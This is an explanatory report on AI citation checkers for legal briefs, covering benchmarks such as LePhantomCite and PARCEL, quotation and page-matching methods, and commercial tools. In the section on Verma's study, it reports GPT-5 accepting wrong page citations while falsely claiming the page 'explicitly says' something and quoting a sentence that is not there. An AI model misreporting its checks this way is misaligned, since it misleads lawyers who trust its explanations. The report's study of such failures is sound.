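Better access would help people without lawyers most, since commercial services charge up to $100 for a search. In Canada, a free public database called CanLII has nearly all court judgments since 2001. An Ontario tribunal said checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues point out that US courts can't assume checking is that easy.

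### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built the LePhantomCite dataset to test how well models find citation errors. It has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, so AI is unlikely to have written any of them. The researchers planted errors of all five types in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts, from a dataset that Dahl and colleagues published in 2024, are language models' statements about what a case decided. Liu and colleagues checked these statements in Westlaw and found only 42 correct. They kept 390 of the 1,300 texts for the final test.

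Planted errors are easier to label than natural ones, but they can also be easier to find. The researchers created fake citations from reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", with random volume and page numbers. This guarantees that the citation is false, but a checker can reject it by comparing the abbreviation with a list of reporters. That check would have missed *Matter of Bourguignon*, which had a real reporter and a plausible volume. The researchers also left alone any citation that CourtListener could not find, and they planted no invented Westlaw numbers, so the benchmark can't show whether a checker would catch an invented Westlaw number.

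The researchers ran five models inside a search agent. At each step, the model picks one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web, opening an opinion or searching its text. It is instructed to pick the action that should reduce its uncertainty most, an idea from the statistical design of experiments. The model judges this in words rather than calculating it. After every action, it updates a written list of the citations, quotations and legal claims in the excerpt, marking each as pending, verified or hallucinated. An earlier agent design without this list lost track of its verdicts as the searches grew longer. Each run lasts at most 30 steps.

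The researchers also tested the same models without the agent, and they tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

| Model | Precision with agent | Recall with agent | Precision alone | Recall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
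| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 35.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | not tested | not tested |

The agent raised every model's recall, but it lowered precision for Gemini and both Qwen models. Searching gives a model more chances to find an error, but it also produces more failed searches that the model can misread.

For every 100 real errors, GPT-5 with the agent caught 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code caught 63 and raised about 20. Claude Code had the higher F1 score, 68.8% against 55.0%. A law clerk who must not miss a fake case might prefer GPT-5's results, given time to check the false alarms. Both would have lower precision in real briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test.

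The table does not show which model is better, because Claude Code uses its own software and method of calling tools. It could also make several searches in one turn, although it averaged 15.4 searches per excerpt, close to GPT-5's 15.3 steps.

### What the agents caught

Recall varied widely by type of error, which the overall figures don't show. The percentages for the five models in the agent are consistent with 314 errors in the test set, divided by type as in the second column below.

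| Error | Number in test (inferred) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 100% | 100% | 58.1% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | 57 | 100% | 100% | 49.1% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 53 | 52.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 42 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 31.0% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 131 | 83.2% | 60.3% | 45.8% | 66.4% |

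GPT-5 caught all 88 errors that a lookup and a name comparison can reveal, but the test included only 31 invented citations. A checker that misses one in ten would still catch all 31 about 4% of the time.

Claude Code's figure for wrong pincites has a 14-point margin of error, far larger than the figure itself. Its percentages also do not fit the error counts that the other models' results imply, so it may have been scored slightly differently.

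By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 missed 49 errors: 25 wrong pincites, 22 instances of misrepresented content and two misquotations. Liu and colleagues found that 36.7% of the misses happened because the agent reached its 30-step limit before checking the citation. Another 30.6% came from unreliable behaviour, such as giving a final answer before checking every citation, overlooking part of the text or returning the answer in the wrong format.

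GPT-5 wasted many steps on repeated searches. In 39.7% of the excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, usually after the first attempt had failed. In 26.4%, it repeated an identical search within an opinion. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched again with slightly different words, found nothing and became less confident in its first result. Software could prevent the exact repeats by storing each search and its result. Only 7.4% of Claude Code's tool calls were exact repeats, but 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed the tool names.

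These problems would grow with a full brief. The median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. GPT-5 used between four and five steps per citation on average, so that brief would take it over 4,000 steps. A plain lookup of 1,000 citations would take about 17 minutes at CourtListener's limit of 60 a minute. Looking up every citation first and using the agent only for those the lookup can't resolve would take fewer agent steps.

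### How the agents handled missing cases

The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, so flagging any of them was a false alarm. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models treat a citation's absence from CourtListener as evidence that it was invented, while stronger models look for other sources. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations elsewhere and left another 33 pending. The pattern is not perfectly regular, since Qwen3.6-27B flagged 62.1% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B flagged only 46.2%.

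Claude Code often ignored the Westlaw or Lexis number and searched for the opinion instead. This avoids false alarms, but a brief that cites a real case with an invented Westlaw number could pass.

A complete database would not eliminate most of GPT-5's false alarms. GPT-5 made 265 correct detections at 40.8% precision, which implies roughly 380 false alarms. Only 33 flagged citations were to cases missing from the database.

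### How the benchmark counts a hit

The benchmark's scoring rule counts a flag as correct even if it covers only part of an error, so several flags can match the same error. Suppose an excerpt contains the false citation "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338". A checker flags the name and the number separately, and also flags a sentence that has no error. Under the rule, two of the three flags are correct, for a precision of 67%, although the checker found one error and raised one false alarm.

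The published formula for recall has the same flaw, since it divides the number of correct flags by the number of errors. If an excerpt had two errors, two flags on one of them would give 100% recall. The software probably counted each error once, because three models scored exactly 100% on non-existent citations, and double counting could have pushed them above that. There is no similar evidence that precision was calculated without double counting.

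Liu and colleagues also assumed at first that the original briefs had no mistakes, so when the GPT-5 agent flagged a lawyer's real typing error, the benchmark counted it as a false alarm. They then reviewed GPT-5's false alarms about non-existent citations, wrong names and misquotations, and added 17 real mistakes to the answer key. For unclear cases, such as "fact checking" against "factchecking", they counted a flag as correct but did not penalise a checker that raised none.

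This correction helps GPT-5 more than its rivals. If another model found a typing error that GPT-5 had overlooked, it would still count as a false alarm under the key. A fairer method would pool the flags from every model and have a lawyer judge them without knowing which model raised them.

### Commercial citation checkers

In *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black surveys seven products for lawyers. They differ mainly in whether they check only that a cited case exists or also check what the brief says about it.

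| Product | What it checks | Price given |
|---|---|---|
| CaseRead | Invented citations, in up to 50,000 characters of pasted text | Free |
| LawDroid CiteCheck AI | Whether citations appear in public databases such as CourtListener | First five documents free |
| BrentWorks CiteSentinel | Whether the cited case law is valid | From $19.99 per document |
| GroundTruth | The text against public records and court documents | Free |
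| Clearbrief Cite Check Report | Citations to cases and to the evidence in the case file | Part of a subscription |
| Beyond Assure | Invented citations, formatting, and whether a case fits the surrounding text | Part of a subscription |
| BriefCatch RealityCheck | Invented citations, misquotations and misstated holdings | Part of a subscription |

The survey gives no error rate for any of them. Black advises buyers to ask about accuracy and about which case law database a product uses. The database matters because a product that searches only CourtListener will have CourtListener's gaps. cite.review's *FAQ* describes a tool that compares each citation with three public databases. Anyone can inspect the tool's code. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use LePhantomCite to test products before buying them.

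General-purpose assistants can now do similar checks. *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener's* (O'Diah, 2026) announced a connection that lets Claude and other assistants search CourtListener's database and verify citations in a conversation. The connection can't yet check whether a case is still good law, because Free Law Project hasn't finished building its citator.

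When LawNext tested LawDroid's citation checker in 2025, it added made-up citations to a brief, and the checker marked them in red as invalid. The checker also marked real cases in red if the brief cited them only by Westlaw number. It showed the same message for both, that the citation was not in CourtListener's database.

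## Checking quotations and page references

Once a lookup has found the cited case, a program can check a quotation by searching the opinion for the quoted words. The search is simple, but it is harder to get the right text and to decide which differences between the brief and the opinion matter.

### Matching a quotation

CourtListener groups a case's opinions, such as the majority opinion and any dissent, into a "cluster". Free Law Project's *Case Law APIs*, a guide for programmers, warns that the number in a case's web address identifies the cluster, so a program that uses it to request an opinion may fetch the wrong text. The program should search every opinion in the cluster and record which one contains the quotation, since a dissent does not state the law. CourtListener's labels do not always show which kind of opinion a record contains, because the most common label, "Combined Opinion",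 covers records that contain several kinds or whose kind is unclear.

Next, the program normalises both texts to remove differences that come only from how they were typed or printed. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models quote medical guidelines, converts everything to lower case, straightens curly quotation marks, uses one kind of dash, reduces runs of spaces to a single space and deletes reference markers. A program for court opinions should also delete page markers and footnote numbers, which can fall in the middle of a sentence.

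Quotation marks inside the text can also prevent an exact search from finding a phrase. A concurring opinion in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* contains the phrase "swallow the final judgment rule", but an exact search would miss it because the opinion has closing quotation marks after "swallow", where a borrowed quotation ends.

Without normalisation, a checker can raise hundreds of false alarms. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of AI answers against professional codes of ethics, a model had to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule. An exact search found only 62% of its 1,343 quotations. The model had left formatting symbols out of another 288 and had shortened or reordered 133 more. Only 85 quotations (6%) were missing from the answers.

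The program that checks quotations needs separate rules for brackets and ellipses. If the brackets enclose one letter, as in "[W]here", the program can delete them and search for "where". If they enclose a whole word, the writer has added or substituted it, so the program splits the quotation there, as it does at an ellipsis, and searches for the text on each side. The pieces must appear in the source in the same order as in the quotation. *Verifiable by Construction* ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones, because a fragment such as "of the" would match almost any document.

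These rules can still pass a quotation that reverses the source's meaning. If an opinion states that "the district court did not abuse its discretion", a brief could quote it as "the district court did . . . abuse its discretion", and both pieces would match the opinion. The program should show a reviewer the words that the ellipsis replaced.

In a quotation marked "(cleaned up)", the writer may also have dropped internal citations and footnote references, as the essay *Cleaning up quotations* proposes. The program therefore has to remove the same material from the opinion before it searches for the quotation.

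### One changed word

Judge Becker's opinion in *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* describes the plaintiffs as "investors who purchased bonds to provide financing for the acquisition and completion" of a casino in Atlantic City. The table shows how a program should treat three quotations of this passage.

| Quotation in a brief | What the search finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "[I]nvestors who purchased bonds to provide financing" | The same words, once the program removes the brackets and the capital | Pass |
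| "investors who purchased bonds . . . for the acquisition and completion" | Both pieces, in order | Pass, showing the omitted words |
| "investors who bought bonds to provide financing" | No match; the closest passage has "purchased" | Fail |

When the exact search fails, the program looks for the most similar passage. *ChemQuests* (2025), a set of chemistry questions drawn from research papers, did this by moving a 400-character window through each paper, 100 characters at a time, and scoring the text inside it.

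When a quotation nearly matches the source, the check should show the reviewer what differs but still fail the quotation. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether research papers are original, measures similarity as twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If a brief quoted all 12 words of Judge Becker's description but changed "purchased" to "bought", it would score 2 × 11 ÷ 24, or 0.92. *OpenNovelty* counts a passage as a match at 0.6 or above, and *ChemQuests* uses a similar measure, based on letters, with a threshold of 80%. The altered quotation would pass both. A 12-word quotation with "not" added would score even higher, at 0.96.

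Liu and colleagues found human errors in older briefs, including misquotations such as "jurisdiction over all" for "jurisdiction of all", and "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping". A correct quotation can also differ from the database text, because CourtListener's copies of older opinions include scanned text with misread characters. Showing the quotation and the database text side by side lets a reviewer tell a scanning error from a change in legal meaning.

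Ordinary code is better suited to checking quotations than a language model's judgement because the quoted words either appear in the opinion or they don't. A string search gives the same result every time and shows where in the opinion the words appear. A language model can easily miss a substituted synonym because the meaning stays the same. Every agent tested on LePhantomCite missed some of its misquotations, but a string search with accurate copies of the opinions would catch them all.

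Legal publishers have long offered tools that check quotations. In 2020, Thomson Reuters announced a Westlaw feature that compares the quotations in a lawyer's document with the originals and lists those that differ. LexisNexis' *Check Quotes* describes a similar tool that also warns when a quotation is not on the cited page.

### Finding the page

Page references are harder to check because the text a court releases usually doesn't include the page numbers. *Open and Timely Access to Final, Official, Citable U.S. Caselaw* (2024) explains that nearly all federal courts below the Supreme Court, and the highest courts of 27 states, still rely on volumes printed by Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis licenses data from Thomson Reuters, its main competitor. Other companies have to buy the books and extract the page numbers.

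Some courts number the paragraphs of their opinions so that writers can cite a passage before the printed volume appears. North Carolina's Supreme Court began doing so in 2021 but stopped two years later, reportedly because the work was too burdensome.

Online databases insert a marker in the text where each printed page begins, a practice called star pagination. One opinion can contain markers for more than one reporter. EGCC's *How do I find the page numbers for a Nexis Uni case?*, a college library guide, gives an example in which \*582 marks a page in one reporter and \*\*864 a page in another. Free Law Project (2013) added markers to much of CourtListener, which made page references possible there for the first time.

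If the markers are present, a program can check the page of a quotation by finding the quoted words, going back to the last marker for the reporter that the brief cites, and comparing that number with the pincite. Using the wrong set of markers would make correct citations look wrong. *Mohawk*, for example, begins on page 599 of the *Supreme Court Reporter* but on page 100 of the *United States Reports*. If the quotation runs across a page break, either page is correct.

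If the markers are missing, the program should report that it could not check the page. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. This helps explain why the agents missed so many wrong pincites.

One brief in those tests cited pages 608–09 of *Mohawk* for two phrases, "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs". The GPT-5 agent found both phrases in CourtListener's copy, which had no page markers. It then searched the web and found text that placed "institutional costs" on page 608 but "swallow" on page 605. The agent reasonably left the page reference unresolved, although this evidence suggests the brief's page range may have been wrong for the "swallow" phrase.

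Lawyers sometimes cite the wrong page. The human errors that Liu and colleagues found include a citation to page 67 of *Benson* for words on page 68, and a citation to pages 815–16 of another case where the correct page was 809.

A string search can't help when the brief paraphrases the opinion. A person or a model has to read the cited page and judge whether it supports the claim.

### Testing models on the cited page

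In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma tested how well models make this judgement. He took real citations from two public collections: CLERC, which contains court opinions, and BriefMe, which contains briefs. After removing procedural and secondary citations, he had 2,064 from opinions and 442 from briefs. He assumed that the original citations were sound, and altered copies of them in three ways:

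- He replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document.
- He replaced it with another case cited nearby in the same opinion. BriefMe lacks the preceding paragraphs, so he could not do this for briefs.
- He kept the case and changed only the page number.

Each prompt contained the paragraph with the citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation gave no page. The models answered yes or no and explained why. A checker that had to find the page itself would have more chances to fail.

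Verma tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 14 configurations. Newer models have since succeeded these. The table shows seven of the configurations.

| Model | Unrelated case caught, opinions | Nearby case caught, opinions | Wrong page caught, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
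|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
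| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

Across all 14 configurations, recall was 93% to 100% when the replacement came from an unrelated document. The abstract gives this range for "wrong-case corruptions" in general but leaves out the nearby cases, where recall was 74% to 93%. GPT-4.1, for example, caught 97.6% of the unrelated cases and only 73.6% of the nearby ones. Writers are more likely to confuse cases on the same subject than unrelated ones, so the lower range is probably a better guide to practice.

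The models detected 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, so that a wrong page stands out more, but he did not test this. The figures for briefs are less certain because at most 145 of the citations had a page number to change, so small differences between models on that test mean little.

High recall sometimes came from rejecting too many citations. GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong page references in opinions, but it also rejected about a third of the sound citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of sound citations but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong page references. False positive rates across all configurations ranged from 4% to 44% on opinions and from 5% to 52% on briefs.

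### Accepting a page on the right topic

The casino citation described earlier shows how these misses happen. Verma changed its pincite from page 364 to page 371. The passage concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts read optimistic statements to investors together with the accompanying warnings. Page 371 describes part of the bond prospectus, the document given to investors.

GPT-5 accepted the citation. It claimed that the page "explicitly says" a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context, and put a sentence to that effect in quotation marks. Page 371 contains no such sentence, although the page comes from the same case and concerns the same prospectus. Verma concludes that models often treat this overlap in topic as support.

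In roughly two thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 missed, its explanation claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. The altered pages cited for *United States v. Seckinger* came from a dissent, but GPT-5 claimed that they emphasised the rule for which the passage cited the majority. A lawyer who relied on the explanation instead of opening the page would have no reason to doubt it.

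The models may have reproduced some of these words from their training data. Many of the cases are famous, and a model that has memorized an opinion could attribute one of its sentences to the wrong page. Verma did not test this explanation.

Most of the passages in the wrong-page test included a direct quotation. When GPT-5 missed an error in one of these passages, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time, so a string search would have flagged the error. In the other 8% of cases, the words did appear on the supposedly wrong page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept the reference.

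The program must still search the right case. The passage in the casino example attributes its quotation to *Rubinstein v. Collins*, a later decision, and adds that *Rubinstein* was "citing" the casino case. The quoted words therefore need not appear in the casino opinion, even on page 364. If the writer had written "quoting", the words should appear in both opinions. A program that ignored this difference would flag correct citations.

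### A stricter prompt

Verma then rewrote the prompt to address these failures, instructing the model to check that any quoted words appear on the page and to reject the citation if they do not. The model was also to check that this page, not just the case in general, supports the specific claim. It was not to write "expressly states" unless it could find the words or a close paraphrase. Verma added an example of a wrong page from the right case.

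Every configuration caught more wrong pages, and every one also rejected more sound citations. The table shows the change for four of them.

| Model | Wrong page caught, opinions | False positive rate, opinions | Wrong page caught, briefs | False positive rate, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 77.0% → 91.0% | 14.4% → 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 82.0% → 89.0% | 14.4% → 21.1% |
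| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 74.8% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more suspicious of every citation instead of better at telling sound ones from false ones. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate on opinions rose by more than its recall. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because on briefs Opus caught 23 more of every 100 wrong pages while rejecting fewer than two more of every 100 sound citations. The time a reviewer would spend on the extra false alarms depends on how common wrong pages are.

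GPT-5's recall on opinions rose by 14.1 percentage points for passages with a direct quotation and by 10.5 points for those without one, so the improvement did not come only from checking quotations. A program could check quotations more reliably, but checking a passage without one requires reading the page for its meaning.

### How reliable the answer key is

Some of the altered citations may still be sound. Courts repeat themselves, so a different page of the same opinion can support the same claim. If a model correctly accepted such a citation, Verma's scoring would count it as a missed error.

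To check his answer key, Verma asked three legal analysts to judge 23 citations from each collection, some original and some altered. On average, they agreed with the key on 88% of the opinion citations and 84% of the brief citations, though one analyst agreed on only 70% of the latter.

Errors in the answer key probably do not explain most of the misses. Suppose 12% of the citations labeled wrong-page in opinions were actually correct, and GPT-5 accepted all of them. Its recall on the remaining citations would be 55.5 ÷ 88, or 63%, so it would still miss more than a third of the real errors.

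But 23 citations are too few to show how often a changed page still supports the claim. The analysts also received the whole cited opinion, while the models received only the cited page, so an analyst could have approved a citation based on support elsewhere in the case. For briefs, it is unclear whether the analysts checked enough wrong pages. According to Verma's appendix, seven of the ten citations from briefs that all three analysts judged had been replaced with a nearby case, but the study could not make that change for briefs.

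Verma also ran a smaller test of a subtler error, replacing a citation with a case that the original authority had criticised or distinguished, meaning that the court had explained why the earlier case did not apply. He suggests that these errors may be even harder to detect than wrong pages, but his figures suggest the opposite. With the original prompt, the models caught 68% to 100% of them, although each set had fewer than 40 altered citations.

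## Checking that a source supports the claim made about it

A brief can cite a real case, quote it accurately and still overstate what the court decided. To catch this, a checker has to compare the meaning of a statement with that of its source. Most systems split the AI's answer into claims, find the relevant passage for each claim, and judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

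### From a sentence to three verdicts

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, quote a short decision from New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. The court affirmed an order in a criminal case. Viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, it found valid reasoning "from which a rational jury could have found" that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law. Suppose a model summarises that passage like this:

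The court affirmed the order, held that a rational jury could have found a violation of section 600(2)(a), and rejected the defendant's argument that the police needed a warrant.

| Claim | Closest text in the passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The court affirmed the order. | "Order affirmed" | Supported |
| The court held that a rational jury could have found a violation of section 600(2)(a). | "a rational jury could have found", followed by the section number | Supported |
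| The court rejected an argument that the police needed a warrant. | None | Not found |

If the summary had stated that the court reversed the order, the verdict on the first claim would be "contradicted". With a single verdict on the whole sentence, the writer would not know which part to fix.

Computer scientists call the judging step natural language inference, and the three verdicts entailment, contradiction and neutral. This step is harder for legal claims than in general fact-checking. Verma notes that general benchmarks use short claims whose evidence is in one sentence or paragraph, while a legal claim can run over several sentences and depend on an analogy with the cited case.

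He also suggests separating the search for the passage from the judgement about whether it supports the claim. If the search returns the wrong passage, the checker will report "not found" for a claim that the opinion supports. Supplying the whole opinion avoids this, but the model then has to find the relevant lines. Either way, the checker needs the opinion's text, and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, urges courts to consider giving free access to official versions of their opinions, partly to improve automatic checking.

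### What splitting can lose

A program that splits sentences might shorten the second claim above to "The defendant violated section 600(2)(a)." The court decided only that a jury could reasonably have reached that conclusion. The shortened claim is stronger than the summary, so a checker could reject a correct sentence.

Dropping a condition from a claim before checking it can also hide an error. Suppose a court held that a confession is admissible if the police gave a warning, and an answer states that it is admissible whether or not they did. If the program reduces the answer to "the confession is admissible", the checker may find support for that claim in the opinion.

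*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a services contract. The answer stated that customers had 45 days to pay an invoice "unless otherwise specified on the applicable Order Form". The judging model split the exception into a separate point and marked it irrelevant to a question about payment terms. A reader who kept only the points marked correct would believe that the 45-day deadline had no exceptions. A safer design keeps each condition or exception attached to its rule and shows the judging model the original sentence alongside each claim.

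Das and colleagues asked a legal expert to review the claims that RefChecker, the program used in the Luxembourg RAG study, had extracted from legal answers. They report that 837 of 851 claims (98%) were valid, but elsewhere in the same study they count 968 extracted claims, of which the expert accepted 838 (87%). Neither figure accounts for statements the program missed, because the expert judged only the extracted claims. Enguehard and colleagues did find omissions. Of the 212 errors they reviewed, 41 came from parts of an answer that the model had skipped, and 34 came from the model splitting the answer differently from the lawyers.

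### From general claim checking to legal versions

The method comes from general fact-checking. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) breaks a text into "atomic facts" and reports the share that external evidence supports. RefChecker (2024) writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the court / affirmed / the order", and gives it one of the three verdicts. That form has no obvious place for an "unless" clause. Claimify (2025) focuses on splitting text into claims, because inaccurate or incomplete claims lead to wrong verdicts.

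Few tools of this kind were built for law. One is RePASs, which scores answers about Gulf financial regulations for contradictions and for whether they cover the obligations in the rules.

General tools can do badly on legal text. Das and colleagues compared RefChecker's verdicts, produced with a 2023 version of GPT-4, with the expert's and found that it did worst on contradictions. The percentages they report imply that it recognised 9 of the 31 contradicted claims and wrongly labelled 62 others as contradicted. Such errors can distort research that relies on the tool. In the Luxembourg RAG study, Das and colleagues report a contradicted claim in 16.6% of GPT-5's civil code answers with keyword search, but a hallucinated claim of any kind in only 8.3%.

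### Models as judges of legal answers

A model can also grade an entire answer. Enguehard and colleagues interviewed four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work, and found that they typically check one assertion at a time against the document, ask whether it is relevant, and then look for omissions. LeMAJ has a model do the same. The model marks each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any missing points. The correctness score is the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and incorrect points.

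On 170 answers about public contracts, this score had a correlation of 0.70 with lawyers' own scores, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers had deliberately made 20 of those answers wrong. On the company's own contracts, the correlation was only 0.26, although LeMAJ still beat the other automatic methods on both sets.

Agreement figures can overstate how well a model judges answers. After rounding, LeMAJ's correctness score matched the lawyers' on 95% of the company's answers. But typically more than 90% of answers were fully correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored nearly as well. After extra training, one version built on Haiku, a small Anthropic model, agreed with 82% of the lawyers' marks but marked no points as incorrect, whereas the lawyers had marked 24 as incorrect.

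Other tests of model judges gave mixed results:

- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes and agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It was stricter than they were, rejecting 15% of the answers they accepted and passing only 3% of those they rejected. The human graders had the official answers in front of them, which a lawyer checking a new brief would not have.
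- In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal judgments that a model had also graded. The grades correlated fairly well on whether the verdict was consistent (0.77), but much less on whether the facts were (0.45).
- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared a model's grades with an examining committee's for a Polish legal qualification, and found that they diverged substantially.

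The *AppellateGen* result matters most for finding hallucinations, since factual consistency is what such a checker has to judge.

### PARCEL: 3,396 claims about New York decisions

Demir and Canbaz built a dataset called PARCEL to test the judging step alone. Each item pairs a full opinion of the New York Court of Appeals with one claim about it, written like an explanatory parenthetical in a legal citation.

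The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to extract more than 700 parentheticals from 85 real briefs. They discarded direct quotations and simple factual summaries, and kept the remaining 180 as examples of style. A model then wrote up to ten supported claims about each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, for a total of 849. Given the full opinion, it also wrote false versions of these claims, about 1,700 that the opinion contradicts and about 850 that it does not address.

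Seven models judged every claim, given only a brief instruction and no worked examples. Newer generations of Gemini and Kimi have since appeared. The last three columns show each model's false entailment rate for each of the two kinds of unsupported claim, then overall.

| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims passed | Not-found claims passed | All unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
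| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 2.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.93 | 3.0% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 9.1% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.90 | 6.7% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 4.4% | 48.8% | 19.2% |

On average, the models passed 15.4% of the not-found claims but only 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Confirming that a claim is absent from an opinion is harder because the model has to search all of it. Llama accounts for much of the gap. Without Llama, the average for not-found claims falls to 9.9%, still more than twice the rate for contradicted ones. Gemini 3 Flash passed both kinds at almost the same rate.

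Accuracy can hide this difference. Kimi was slightly more accurate than GLM overall but passed more unsupported claims. Llama judged 81% of all claims correctly but passed nearly half of those that the opinion did not address.

### The hardest alterations

PARCEL's false claims came from seven kinds of alteration. The table shows how often the models chose the correct verdict for each.

| Alteration | Correct verdict | Average accuracy | Range across models |
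|---|---|---|---|
| Change a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Contradicted | 0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Reverse the outcome | Contradicted | 0.96 | 0.91–0.99 |
| Swap a name for another in the same opinion | Contradicted | 0.91 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Attribute the majority's ruling to the dissent, or the reverse | Contradicted | 0.86 | 0.77–0.98 |
| Add a plausible procedural detail | Not found | 0.81 | 0.45–0.97 |
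| Claim that the court declined to address an argument nobody had discussed | Not found | 0.80 | 0.66–0.93 |
| Add a relevant precedent that the opinion never mentions | Not found | 0.72 | 0.24–0.95 |

The hardest contradictions to detect were claims that confused the majority with the dissent. Such a claim may match a passage perfectly, so the checker can find the error only by working out which judge wrote the passage. Software could help by labelling each part of the opinion with its author and type before the model reads it.

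Invented references to precedents were the hardest alteration to detect overall, and Llama detected only 24% of them. Ordinary code would do better, because it could extract every case name from the claim, search the opinion for each one, and flag the claim if any were missing. It would have to allow for abbreviations, as a citation lookup does.

### When legal knowledge overrides the text

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims on which at least six of the seven models failed. One claim described the section 600(2)(a) appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gives the section number but does not describe the offence. Many of the models passed the claim anyway, apparently because they had learned in training what the section covers.

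The answer key marks this claim as not found. That is correct if the opinion is the only source, but the description is legally accurate, and few judges would object to it in a brief. A checker could fetch the statute and record that the claim depends on both texts. Passing the claim from memory is riskier, because the model would also pass it if its knowledge were wrong or the legislature had since amended the section.

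Models can also make the opposite mistake. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models tend to over-trust false information from an authoritative-looking source when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and that larger models do so more. Telling a checker to rely only on the supplied text may prevent the mistake in the traffic case, but a forged or altered opinion could then lead the checker to pass a false claim. The checker therefore has to fetch opinions from a trusted database, not from the person who submitted the brief.

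### How far to trust the PARCEL scores

Gemini 3 Flash Preview got the highest score, but it probably wrote the claims as well as extracting the examples, since it is the only model Demir and Canbaz name when describing how they built the dataset. If it misread an opinion while writing a claim, it could misread it the same way while checking, and its answer would be scored as correct. This might also explain its unusually small gap between contradicted and not-found claims. The advantage does not seem to extend to the whole Gemini family, since Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for fifth place. Kimi's 0.95 and GLM's 0.94 are safer estimates of what a good model could do on these claims.

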